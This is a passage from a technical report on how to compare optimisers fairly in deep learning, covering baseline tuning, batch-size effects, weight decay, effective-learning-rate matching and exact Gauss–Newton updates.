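Wilson and colleagues found that adaptive methods generalise worse than SGD, but the difference nearly disappeared with better tuning. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) reran the VGG experiment on CIFAR-10 with the original code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, as Wilson and colleagues had, Adam and RMSProp again had higher test error. When they also tuned the momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimisers had nearly identical test error. In Choi and colleagues' own set-up, tuning the learning-rate schedule was enough to remove the difference.

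Choi and colleagues argue that some optimisers include others as special cases. With a large enough $\epsilon$, Adam becomes SGD with momentum at a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$, so with enough tuning Adam can't do worse than SGD with momentum. In their experiments on image and language tasks, no optimiser did worse than one of its special cases by more than the error bars. They gave each optimiser its own search space, ran 10, 50 or 100 trials per task, and checked that the best setting was never at the edge of the space. Fewer than 20 trials were often enough, but only after earlier trials had narrowed the space.

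This is good advice for choosing an optimiser, but it creates a problem for testing $P$. The best $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. For one ImageNet classifier trained with NAdam, a close relative of Adam, it was 9,475. With an $\epsilon$ that large, $P$ is very close to a multiple of the identity. If well-tuned Adam generalises as well as SGD, that might only be because the tuning made it nearly equivalent to SGD.

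An experiment on regularisation should therefore include one arm with a tuned $\epsilon$ and another with $\epsilon$ small enough to leave $P$ intact. It should also log how $\epsilon$ compares with $\sqrt v$. The same applies to damping in K-FAC.

Baselines for language models have had similar problems. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. For a model of 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for several new optimisers. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were about 1.1 times as fast.

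The best weight decay coefficient was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron (a version of PSGD) and 0.6 for Lion (a form of sign descent with momentum). Kron beat AdamW only with its larger coefficient. Using 0.1 for all three would have seemed like a controlled comparison but put Lion and Kron at a disadvantage.

The best weight decay coefficients don't transfer between studies either. Frans and colleagues found a best coefficient of 0.001 for PSGD, 500 times smaller than Wen and colleagues' value for Kron. For Adam, most of the disagreement is only apparent. Frans and colleagues' best coefficient was 1.0 at a learning rate of 0.001, while Wen and colleagues used 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.008 for their smallest model. If both studies multiply the coefficient by the learning rate, the weights shrink by a fraction of 0.0010 per step in the first and 0.0008 in the second.

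Wen and colleagues searched by coordinate descent. They changed one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no single change did. With eight settings, this takes a manageable amount of compute, but the search can get stuck where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ have to change together, as on the diagonal Loshchilov and Hutter found.

Detecting smaller differences between optimisers requires a finer hyperparameter search. Frans and colleagues estimate that comparing language models to within 0.005 in validation loss requires finding the best learning rate to within a factor of 1.33 and the best weight decay to within a factor of 1.78. For differences of 0.01, a factor of 1.78 for the learning rate and about 3 for the weight decay is enough. The gap between Adam and Muon in their experiments was about 0.02, so a grid that only tries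 powers of ten could easily produce or hide it. Wen and colleagues saw the same sensitivity when doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over Mars, a variant of AdamW.

Tuning the baseline at one scale may not be enough. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* proposes shrinking Muon's weights in proportion to $\lambda\eta^2$ instead of $\lambda\eta$. When *Tune the Baseline First* tuned both methods equally, about 90% of the reported gain disappeared in small models. But the remainder was real, and it grew from 10% to 21% of the original gap as the number of active parameters increased eightfold. The best products for the two methods also moved further apart, so carrying one tuned value up to larger models would have increasingly favoured one method.

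### Batch size

A ranking of optimisers at one batch size may not hold at another, even if each optimiser is perfectly tuned. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (October 2026) trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens with Adam, Lion, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, and retuned each optimiser at every batch size. SOAP (in a variant called KL-SOAP) had the lowest validation loss with batches of 128,000 to one million tokens, by up to 0.012. With batches of two million, it came third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens and 0.0037 higher at two million.

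Weight decay does not appear to cause the switch. Dang and colleagues repeated the comparison with HyperBall, which replaces decay by resetting each weight matrix to a fixed Frobenius norm after every step. SOAP still led at the smaller batch sizes, though by only 0.0003 at one million tokens, and Shampoo still led at two million. Adding fixed-norm runs is useful in any comparison of optimisers, because the size of the weights then can't differ between them.

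A quadratic loss with two weights shows how a ranking can reverse even with perfect tuning. Let one direction be sharp, with a curvature of 10 and no gradient noise, and the other flat, with a curvature of 0.01 and a noise variance of 1 per example. Both weights start at 1, and the budget is 100,000 examples. After choosing the best constant learning rate for each case, the expected final losses are:

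| | Batch of 1 (100,000 steps) | Batch of 1,000 (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0006 | 0.0034 |
| Newton's method | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

Newton's method divides each gradient by the curvature, so it learns both directions at the same rate but multiplies the noise in the flat direction by 100. With a batch of one, SGD takes enough steps to learn the flat direction slowly and keep the noise low. With a batch of 1,000, it takes only 100 steps and the sharp direction limits its learning rate to less than 0.2, so it covers only about 17% of the distance in the flat direction. Dang and colleagues prove that such reversals exist for any large enough budget, with or without tuned momentum.

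Experimenters can't rely on formulas to adjust the settings in place of retuning. Dang and colleagues tested 216 rules for carrying Muon's settings from one batch size to larger ones. For language models, the best single rule kept the learning rates fixed and raised the decay coefficient in proportion to the batch size. This keeps the total shrinkage over the run roughly constant, since a batch 16 times larger means 16 times fewer steps. On a set of five million CIFAR-like images, the best rule raised the learning rates in proportion to the square root of the batch size and did not change the decay coefficients. Applying either rule to the other task would have mistuned Muon's decay.

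Batch size may also explain why careful benchmarks disagree. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size. Their own experiments used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the most thoroughly tuned experiments in the other study used at most 100,000. In the opposite direction, Vyas and colleagues reported that SOAP's advantage over Shampoo grows with batch size, although they used a different model and the original version of SOAP.

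These language-model results concern how well each optimiser fits in one pass, so they say little about regularisation. But batch size affects the basic experiment in the same way when the data repeat. Zhang and colleagues also trained ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 with larger batches, and these are K-FAC-F's leads over SGD in test accuracy:

| Batch size | No decay | Decoupled decay |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
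| 2,000 | 6.26 | 0.26 |

K-FAC-F looks far better than SGD at the larger batch size without weight decay, but the two are almost equal at both batch sizes once decay is tuned. Zhang and colleagues also found that the training loss did not fall to zero in the large-batch experiments without decay. Some of K-FAC-F's six-point lead may therefore come from a difference in how well the optimisers fit the training data, but we cannot tell from the final accuracies alone.

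## Matching the effective learning rate

Weight decay keeps the weights small, and an update of a given length changes the direction of small weights more than that of large ones. An optimiser may therefore do better with decay only because it takes larger steps relative to its weights. To find out how much of the benefit comes from this, an experimenter can switch decay off and raise the learning rate until the relative steps match those taken with decay.

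### How the size of the weights sets the step

In a layer followed by normalisation, only the direction of the weights affects the loss, so an update changes the loss only by turning the weights. An update of length 1 perpendicular to the weights turns them by 2.9 degrees if their norm is 20 and by 5.7 degrees if it is 10.

For normalised updates, the effective learning rate is $\eta/\|W\|$. For SGD it is $\eta/\|W\|^2$, because halving these weights also doubles their gradient. For K-FAC without damping, it does not depend on the norm. Turning off weight decay therefore changes the effective learning rate most for SGD and least for K-FAC.

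Without decay, the weights grow. Changing the size of scale-invariant weights doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to them. Assume that every update is perpendicular too and has length $b$ before the learning rate multiplies it. By Pythagoras, each step adds $\eta^2b^2$ to the squared norm. Once the starting weights no longer matter, the norm after $t$ steps is about $\eta b\sqrt t$, and the relative step is

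$$\frac{\eta b}{\|W_t\|}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt t}.$$

A higher constant learning rate lengthens the steps but also enlarges the weights by the same factor, so after 50,000 steps the relative step is about 0.0045 at any constant rate.

*MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026) constructs an even slower worst case, in which every Muon update points directly away from zero. The norm then grows in proportion to $t$, so the effective learning rates add up to only about $\log t$. With decay or a fixed norm, their sum grows in proportion to $t$.

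### The equilibrium between growth and decay

Decoupled decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ before the update lengthens them again:

$$\|W_{t+1}\|^2=(1-\eta\lambda)^2\|W_t\|^2+\eta^2b^2 .$$

The norm levels off when the two effects cancel. Ignoring the tiny term in $\eta^2\lambda^2$, this happens when $2\eta\lambda\|W\|^2=\eta^2b^2$, so

$$\|W\|=b\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}},\qquad \text{relative step}=\frac{\eta b}{\|W\|}=\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

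With $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the relative step is $\sqrt{0.002}$, or about 0.045, so each step turns the weights by 2.6 degrees. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives this state for several optimisers and gives it that name. In a ResNet-50 image classifier and a small language model, the average rotation of the scale-invariant layers settled at the predicted value.

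The ratio $\eta/\lambda$ sets the norm and the product $\eta\lambda$ sets the relative step. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) checked this with two AdamW runs, one with $\eta=0.002$ and $\lambda=0.2$ and the other with $\eta=0.004$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The training losses were nearly identical, and the tracked attention weights were about twice as large in the second run, as the formula predicts.

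Many runs never reach equilibrium. The gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value shrinks by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$ per step, which gives a time constant of 500 steps in the example. With the AdamW settings in PyTorch's sample code for Muon (a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.01), the time constant would be about 170,000 steps.

Keeping $\eta\lambda$ constant is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the steps. Even with the product fixed, changing the learning rate also changes the steps of biases and normalisation gains, which usually have no decay. Partly for this reason, accuracy changed noticeably when Kosson and colleagues varied $\eta$ and $\lambda$ at a constant product on CIFAR-10.

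Momentum changes the formula because successive updates overlap and are no longer perpendicular to the weights. These are the relative steps that Kosson and colleagues' formulas give for scale-invariant weights at $\eta\lambda=0.001$:

| Optimiser | Relative step |
|---|---|
| SGD without momentum | 0.045 |
| SGD, momentum 0.9 | 0.032 |
| AdamW, $\beta_1=0.9$ | 0.010 |
| Lion, $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.99$ | 0.007 |

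Muon has no such simple formula. The analysis by Wen and colleagues, which treats the gradients as pure noise, implies a value between 0.007 and 0.045 at a momentum of 0.95. Two optimisers with the same learning rate and weight decay can therefore turn their weights at very different speeds.

### The matching procedure

The control for one optimiser takes three runs with the same starting weights and data order:

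1. Train with decay, and record $\eta_t/\|W_t\|$ for every weight matrix at every step.
2. Train without decay. Before each step, multiply the recorded value by the current norm of the same matrix, and use the result as that matrix's learning rate.
3. Train without decay at the original learning rate.

Suppose that at some step the first run has a learning rate of 0.01 and a matrix of norm 50, so its effective learning rate is 0.0002. If the same matrix has a norm of 100 in the second run, it needs twice the learning rate, 0.02, to match. (Under SGD it would need four times the rate, because its gradient would also be half as large.) Biases and gains should keep their original learning rate, since decay never changed their steps.

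The difference between the first and third runs is the total effect of decay. If the second run reproduces the first, decay acted by changing the step size. Any remaining gap between those two runs is either another effect of decay or an error in the matching. A useful check is to repeat the experiment in the other direction, with decay on and the learning rate lowered to match the run without decay.

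In an exactly scale-invariant network, the match would be perfect. *HyperTransfer* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that two runs have the same loss throughout if their weights start in the same direction and turn in the same way at each step. When the directions agree, the two gradients differ only in size, which Muon discards. Momentum complicates this because it averages gradients from steps when the weights had different norms, so *HyperTransfer* rescales each gradient before adding it to the average.

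The simple ratio $\eta/\|W\|$ also counts the part of the update that points along the weights, which doesn't turn them. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact angle and adjusts the learning rate to match that instead. The correction is usually small. If the cosine between the update and the weights is 0.2, the perpendicular part has 98% of the update's length.

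### Matching different optimisers

Two optimisers with the same effective learning rate $\eta/\|W\|$ can still turn the weights by different amounts, because their updates differ in length. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, sign descent's update has a Frobenius norm of 1,000, while Muon's has a norm of about 32 before any rescaling. At the same effective learning rate, sign descent would therefore turn the weights about 30 times as far.

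The experimenter should match the relative step instead, which includes the length of the update:

$$\text{relative step}=\frac{\eta\,\|D_\perp\|}{\|W\|},$$

where $D_\perp$ is the part of the update perpendicular to the weights. To get a relative step of 0.01 with perpendicular updates and a weight norm of 20, Muon needs a learning rate of 0.0063 and sign descent one of 0.0002.

Two optimisers with equal relative step sizes can still move the weights different distances if their momentum differs. Under the same noise model, AdamW's successive steps of 0.010 in the table are so correlated that, over a long stretch, the weights turn as far as they would with independent steps of 0.045. The angle turned over a longer window, say 100 steps, is therefore worth logging along with the single-step angle.

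Matching the relative step is also different from tuning it separately for each optimiser. If AdamW works best at a relative step of 0.005 and Muon at 0.02, matching them at either value puts one at a disadvantage. Sweeping the relative step for both optimisers and comparing the whole curves avoids this. If a preconditioner does better at every relative step, the amount of turning cannot explain its advantage.

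### Tests on image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues ran an early version of the matching experiment in 2018, training a ResNet32 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the growth of the weights cut SGD's effective learning rate tenfold in the first 50 passes through the data. With decay, the effective learning rate stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions in the learning rate.

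They then trained without decay but, after every pass, rescaled each normalised layer to the norm it had at the same point in the run with decay. The rescaling leaves the predictions unchanged at that moment and affects only later steps. It removed almost all of the gap in test accuracy, which was about four percentage points in their main results. Adding ordinary decay to the final layer removed the rest.

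Decay is still a regulariser under this finding. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that larger effective steps amplify mini-batch noise, which regularises the network. But the finding means that a preconditioned optimiser could gain or lose test accuracy just by taking larger or smaller relative steps, without being biased towards different solutions at a given step size. The experiment used SGD, and they published the result as curves without error bars.

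Kosson and colleagues extended the test to AdamW. Their rotational variant holds the norm of each neuron's weights constant and turns the weights by the equilibrium amount at every step, so no decay is necessary. The scores for the first three rows are test accuracy in per cent, and the last row is BLEU, a measure of translation quality:

| Task | AdamW, decay | AdamW, no decay | Rotational variant, same settings | Rotational variant, light tuning |
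|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, batch of 128 | 92.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10, batch of 2,048 | 91.5 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| ImageNet | 72.1 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| German–English translation | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 | 34.7 |

On the image tasks, controlling the rotation recovered the performance that AdamW lost without weight decay. The translation run was nowhere near equilibrium and its decay was too weak to matter, so the equilibrium formula gave steps that were far too small until Kosson and colleagues retuned it. The matching procedure avoids this error because it uses the recorded steps of a real run.

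The same study gives another possible explanation for why an L2 penalty works badly with Adam. Under the penalty, the equilibrium relative step depends on the size of the gradient, which varies between layers. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the layers' rotation speeds differed by a factor of about 30 under the L2 penalty but were similar under decoupled decay. Forcing the speeds to be equal roughly closed the gap of half a percentage point between the two methods. So when an optimiser does better with decoupled decay than with an L2 penalty, the reason may be uneven relative steps across layers rather than the penalty that $P$ defines. Experimenters should compare the relative steps layer by layer, because a network-wide average would hide these differences.

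### Matched runs in language-model pretraining

Liu, Zheng and colleagues report the most extensive tests in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (August 2026). In their main experiment, they chose one schedule for the effective learning rate and produced it in several ways. The learning rate rose steadily in one run, fell in another and oscillated in a third. After each step, they rescaled the weights so that $\eta/\|W\|$ still followed the chosen schedule.

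They made 26 such comparisons, covering models from about 100 million to one billion parameters, three text datasets, and AdamW, Muon and Signum. For each, they measured the average absolute difference between the smoothed training losses of a run and its reference. The median was 0.0025, and none reached 0.005. Changing only the random starting weights of one model gave a larger difference, 0.011, and changing only the data order gave 0.016.

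In a separate test of weight decay, Liu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model using AdamW with $\lambda=0.1$, then trained it again without decay, adjusting only the learning rate to match the first run. The second run stayed within 0.0048 of the first on average. Because its weights kept growing, its learning rate had to rise to about 0.04, more than 20 times the usual peak for this model. The match also held in the opposite direction.

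An error of 0.005 is small enough to study a gap of about 0.02, like that between Adam and Muon in Frans and colleagues' comparison, but too large to explain leads of 0.003 or 0.004, such as those between Muon and Shampoo at different batch sizes. Liu and colleagues also used the same base optimiser on both sides of each comparison. Their results show that decay acts much like a learning-rate schedule, but not that two preconditioners with equal relative steps would reach the same loss.

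The match is good only under certain conditions:

| Change to the 124-million-parameter model | Average difference in loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0023 |
| No normalisation of attention queries and keys | 0.0052 |
| The same, with normalisation gains also fixed | 0.0184 |

The last result is odd, because fixing the gains makes the network more nearly scale-invariant, which should improve the match. Matching also got worse when the learning rate and norm oscillated faster, with the error rising from 0.0028 at two cycles per run to 0.0075 at 32. Liu and colleagues leave the cause open. The gains may compensate for changes in the size of the weights but need time to do so, which would fit both results. A gain can cancel the scale of an adjacent matrix, as Wen and colleagues point out. Anyone using the procedure on a different architecture should first check it with two runs of the same optimiser.

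These experiments also explain why decay often helps only late in a language-model run. A larger effective learning rate makes more lasting progress, but it also keeps the weights jittering, which temporarily raises the loss. When the learning rate falls near the end, the jitter fades and the loss drops to reflect that progress. Liu and colleagues used this to improve on decay. They first kept the norm close to that of a run with $\lambda=0.3$, then let the weights grow faster than in that run towards the end, which shrank the late steps. The final loss was lower, although the weights were larger.

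### What happens after decay stops

In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (November 2026), Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues separate the act of shrinking the weights from its later consequences. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Muon and applied decay only during the first 44% of the run. When decay stopped, the loss was 0.26 higher than in a run that had never used it. The run with temporary decay overtook that run after 73% of training, and its final loss was 0.028 lower than that run's and 0.026 lower than that of the best run with constant decay.

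When weight decay stopped, the weights were 12–16% as large as in the untreated run. They were still only 60–66% as large at the end, so the treated run kept taking larger steps relative to its weights, even though both runs used the same update rule once decay had stopped.

The growth formula explains why the difference lasts so long. With perpendicular updates of constant length and no decay, the inverse square of the relative step rises by about 1 per step. Suppose two runs have relative steps of 0.045 and 0.030 when decay stops. Their inverse squares are about 500 and 1,100. After 5,000 more steps, they are about 5,500 and 6,100. The gap is still about 600, but it is now a small part of each total, so the relative steps are within about 5% of each other. In Arefin and colleagues' 162-million-parameter model, the ratio between the two runs' relative steps fell from 1.6–1.8 at step 400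 to about 1.1 at step 2,800.

One experiment tested whether the larger steps caused the improvement by removing the differences in norm. It held every weight matrix of the 162-million-parameter model at its initial norm and replayed the relative steps recorded from each Muon run. The steps from the run with early decay gave a final loss 0.022–0.023 lower than those from the run without it, compared with a difference of 0.017 between the original runs. Most of the gain came from the steps after decay had stopped. Replaying the steps from the run without early decay for the first 320 updates, and those from the run with early decay thereafter, still gave 0.018 of the 0.022 reduction.

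They also swapped the norms in ordinary Muon runs. When they rescaled the untreated model to the treated model's norms at the point where decay stopped, it gained 96% of the benefit at 162 million parameters and 91% at 405 million. The rescaling initially raised the loss by 0.06 and 0.17, respectively, so this network was not exactly scale-invariant. Rescaling the treated model to the untreated model's norms removed 97% and 71% of the benefit. The weaker result at 405 million parameters suggests that something besides norms may also contribute, such as a difference in the direction of the weights.

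Smaller weights and larger steps don't always lower the loss. At all three model sizes tested, applying weight decay for 10% of the run lowered the final loss when it came at the start but raised it when it began 60% of the way through, although the weights shrank by the same factor in both cases. Early decay, however, made an AdamW model with 405 million parameters worse. Arefin and colleagues don't explain which sequence of relative steps is best, and they used a single seed for most configurations outside the replicated comparisons.

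So switching decay off partway through a run is not equivalent to training without decay. Decay used in pretraining can also affect fine-tuning. It may leave two pretrained models with weights of different sizes, and the same learning rate will then rotate those weights at different speeds, even if fine-tuning uses no decay.

### Fixing the norm instead of using decay

Hyperball, the fixed-norm method from the batch-size comparison, makes decay unnecessary. Wen and colleagues, who introduced it in June 2026, fix the Frobenius norm of the update as well as that of the weights:

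$$W_{t+1}=R\;\mathrm{N}\big(W_t-\eta R\;\mathrm{N}(D_t)\big),\qquad \mathrm{N}(X)=\frac{X}{\|X\|_F},$$

where $R$ is the norm of the initial weights. If the update is perpendicular to the weights, the relative step is simply $\eta$. Any optimiser can supply $D_t$. Wen and colleagues apply the method to the attention and feed-forward matrices and train embeddings and gains with Adam.

At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would need an estimated 20–30% more tokens to match the loss of Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. Most of Hyperball's extra gain over decay seems to come from the schedule of relative steps. Liu and colleagues changed only the learning rate of ordinary Muon with decay and matched the loss of a Hyperball run to within 0.0012 after an initial transient. Xiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by matching angles.

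The same nominal schedule can produce different relative steps under the two methods. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, the effective learning rate also fell to a tenth under Hyperball, but it fell to an average of 0.047 of its peak under ordinary Muon, whose weights had grown. Hyperball still did better after they equalised this final ratio, but Muon gained the same advantage when they gave it Hyperball's whole effective learning rate schedule. A constant norm isn't necessarily the best choice. The MuonGS method of Glentis and colleagues removes only the part of the update that points along the weights, so the norm still grows slowly. In long runs it reached a lower loss than Muon with Hyperball, with an estimated speed-up of up to about 15%, measured in training tokens.

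Hyperball is still convenient for comparing preconditioners, because the experimenter sets the relative step directly and no optimiser uses a weight penalty. In the Hyperball runs of Dang and colleagues, which used no decay on any parameter, Adam and Lion had a higher validation loss than Muon, SOAP and Shampoo at every batch size. The advantage of these matrix methods over Adam in pretraining therefore does not depend on weight decay, but it may still depend partly on step size, since each optimiser had its own tuned learning rate.

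Two models with the same Frobenius norm can also differ in their singular values, and Muon's decay can push these towards equality. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, tested whether a constraint of that kind helps in itself. In their control, each row of a weight matrix has a direction of fixed length and a separate learned size. The other versions also force the rows within each block to be perpendicular to one another, which makes the singular values of the block's direction matrix equal. The effective learning rate of the directions is the same at every block size, so the comparison isolates the extra constraint. These are the final validation losses:

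| Method | 360 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon with tuned decay | 2.475 | 2.197 | 2.036 |
| Muon with Hyperball | 2.469 | 2.191 | 2.031 |
| Fixed-length row directions | 2.462 | 2.184 | 2.024 |
| The same, perpendicular in blocks of 32 | 2.467 | 2.186 | 2.025 |

Controlling the row norms helped, but making the rows perpendicular did not. Part of the penalty in the last row of the table comes from the freedom that the constraint removes. When Hu and colleagues restored that freedom with an extra learned matrix, blocks of 32 came within 0.001 of the control but never clearly beat it. Much larger blocks did worse.

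Hu and colleagues also re-examined five earlier methods that reported gains from orthogonality and traced each gain to something else. In two cases the original code stored the AdamW baseline's weights in a 16-bit format, and storing them in a 32-bit format lowered the baseline's loss by 0.08 to 0.15. Step size matters here too, because rounding in the 16-bit format erases any change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight, so a baseline whose weights have grown large can lose many of its updates.

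### When the data repeat

Nearly all the precise matching results concern loss in language-model pretraining, where the model sees most examples only once, so they do not rule out other effects of decay when the data repeat. Liu and colleagues restrict their claim to loss and warn that runs with matching losses may still differ in weights, internal representations and performance on other tasks.

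For repeated data, the evidence from Zhang and colleagues and from Kosson and colleagues agrees, but it comes from a few image classifiers in which normalisation cancels the effect of most weights' size. In a network without normalisation, weight decay can also change the function, as it did when it reduced the Jacobian norm of networks trained with K-FAC, and no choice of learning rate is guaranteed to reproduce that change. Matching the effective learning rate with K-FAC also requires adjusting the damping as the weights grow.

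Arefin and colleagues ran one small test with repeated text, training their 162-million-parameter model for 1.68 passes over two billion tokens. Early decay beat a weak constant decay by 0.013, compared with 0.011 when no text repeated. But 1.68 passes give the model little opportunity to memorise the text, and both runs used decay.

A stronger test would train a network for many passes over a small dataset with two optimisers. Each optimiser would be run with tuned weight decay and again without decay, keeping the relative step sizes the same. If removing decay raises the test loss, decay was doing something besides setting the relative step size. If the test loss rises more for one optimiser than for the other, that extra effect of decay depends on the preconditioner.

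## Telling better generalisation from faster fitting

An optimiser can also have a lower test loss simply because it got further through training. At a fixed number of steps, the faster optimiser usually has the lower training loss, and until a model starts to overfit, its test loss falls along with its training loss. These are invented numbers for two optimisers that train the same network on the same reused dataset:

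| Passes | Fast optimiser, training loss | Fast optimiser, test loss | Slow optimiser, training loss | Slow optimiser, test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

The fast optimiser speeds up training but slightly harms generalisation. It reaches a training loss of 0.40 after 10 passes, with a test loss of 0.75. The slow optimiser takes 20 passes to reach the same training loss, but its test loss is then 0.71. The fast optimiser also does worse at training losses of 0.60 and 0.20. An experimenter who compared the two after 10 passes would wrongly conclude that the fast optimiser generalises better, because the slow optimiser's test loss is still 0.80 at that stage.

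### Comparing models at the same training loss

A matched-loss comparison uses this second way of reading the table, but it is easy to get wrong because most training code logs an average over recent batches. If the loss is falling by 0.10 per pass, an average over the last pass is about 0.05 too high, and the error is larger for the faster optimiser. Data augmentation and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) raise the logged loss further. It is safer to save checkpoints and measure their loss on a fixed sample of training examples, with augmentation and dropout off.

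The training losses also have to match closely. As training loss falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the fast optimiser's test loss falls by 0.09, or 0.45 per unit of training loss. A mismatch of 0.02 in training loss would therefore create a false difference of about 0.009 in test loss, as large as many of the gains that optimiser papers report.

The learning-rate schedule can also confound comparisons at equal training loss. A fast optimiser may reach the target loss halfway through its run, while the learning rate is high and the weights are still fluctuating. A slow one may reach it near the end, after the fluctuations have died down. The two checkpoints then differ in learning rate and noise as well as in optimiser. One way to avoid this is to train with each optimiser for several different lengths, decaying the learning rate fully each time, and compare finished runs with equal training loss.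 This takes much more compute.

When two optimisers are compared at the same loss, the one that took more steps to reach it has also had more weight decay, even if both shrink the weights equally at each step. Suppose both shrink the weights by 0.1% per step, and one reaches the target loss after 1,000 steps and the other after 2,000. A weight that received no other updates would keep 37% of its size in the first run and 14% in the second.

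For classifiers, equal training loss may not mean an equally good fit. Once a network labels every training example correctly, it can lower its cross-entropy loss by making its outputs larger. In a two-class problem, a correct example with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.0067. Doubling the final layer's weights cuts that to 0.00005 without changing any predicted class, but it raises the loss on a test example that the network gets wrong by a margin of 2 from 2.1 to 4.0. Weight decay limits the size of the final layer's weights, so it can change which checkpoints have equal training loss and how high their test losses are. Dividing the outputs by a single number, chosen on validation data, before measuring the test loss removes most of this effect. The comparison should also include test accuracy, because this rescaling doesn't change it.

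### Plotting the two losses against each other

Any single target loss is arbitrary, and the ranking of two optimisers can change with the target. Plotting test loss against training loss over the whole run compares them at every target. If both optimisers trace the same curve, they differ only in how fast they move along it. In the invented table, the slow optimiser's test loss is 0.04 or 0.05 lower wherever the two curves overlap.

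The learning rate alone can separate two curves, as it did in D'Angelo and colleagues' SGD runs, so a lower curve still doesn't prove that the preconditioner $P$ is responsible. An experimenter should plot each optimiser at several learning rates, and treat a gap between optimisers as meaningful only if it is larger than the spread within each one. They should also repeat the runs with different seeds, because a hundred checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and data order, and so count as closer to one observation than a hundred.

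The plot doesn't help in one-pass training, where differences between models with the same loss can appear only on other tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), by Hong Liu, Xie and colleagues, provides older evidence of such differences. They trained language models on simplified datasets until they reached the lowest possible pretraining loss. Downstream performance still varied with the training algorithm, model size and how long training continued after the loss had converged.

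The curves also have to overlap in training loss. If one optimiser stalls at a training loss of 0.5, we can't tell from its curve how it would generalise at 0.2. The best-known recent evidence against second-order methods has this problem.

### Exact Gauss–Newton updates

Most experiments with second-order methods use damping and an approximation such as K-FAC's, so a bad result could come from either of these rather than from the use of curvature. Buffelli, McGowan and colleagues (2024) removed the approximation in *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* by choosing a type of network for which an exact Gauss–Newton step is practical to compute.

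Let $J$ be the derivative of the network's outputs on a batch with respect to its weights, and $e$ the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs. Gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta J^\top e$. Gauss–Newton changes them by $-\eta J^+e$, where $J^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $J$, which amounts to using $P=(J^\top J)^+$. For a small step, the outputs on the batch then change by

$$\text{gradient descent:}\quad -\eta\, JJ^\top e, \qquad\qquad \text{Gauss–Newton:}\quad -\eta\, JJ^+ e=-\eta\, e ,$$

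provided the network has enough weights to move every output independently.

Suppose the batch contains two similar images, each with one output, and $JJ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$. Gradient descent corrects the outputs at a rate of 1.9 if both are too high by the same amount, but at a rate of only 0.1 if one is too high and the other too low by the same amount. Gauss–Newton corrects both kinds of error at a rate of 1, so when the second kind comes from a wrong label, it fits that label as fast as it fits what the images have in common. Whitening had the same effect in Wadia and colleagues' analysis.

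For the larger of Buffelli and colleagues' networks, $J$ would have over a trillion entries. They avoid computing it by using reversible networks, where each layer's input can be calculated from its output. They can then trace a desired change in the final outputs back to the change required at each layer. Each layer is linear in its trainable weights, so finding the weight change is an ordinary least-squares problem. Each of the $L$ layers supplies $1/L$ of the total change.

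The networks had 12 million weights for MNIST and 147 million for CIFAR-10. On a fixed set of 1,024 images, with the whole set in every batch, Gauss–Newton converged much faster than Adam or SGD. On the full datasets, with batches of 1,024, it started well and then stalled. Adam reached lower training and test losses, and on CIFAR-10 even SGD eventually overtook Gauss–Newton. In a run of 1,000 passes on CIFAR-10, Gauss–Newton did no better than it had after 50, and its training loss rose after about 150.

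So the "poor generalization" in the title is mainly poor training. We would expect an optimiser with a higher training loss to have a higher test loss, whatever its implicit bias. The paper plots both losses against the number of passes, but to judge generalisation in this report's sense, we would need Adam's test loss when its training loss equalled the level at which Gauss–Newton stalled.

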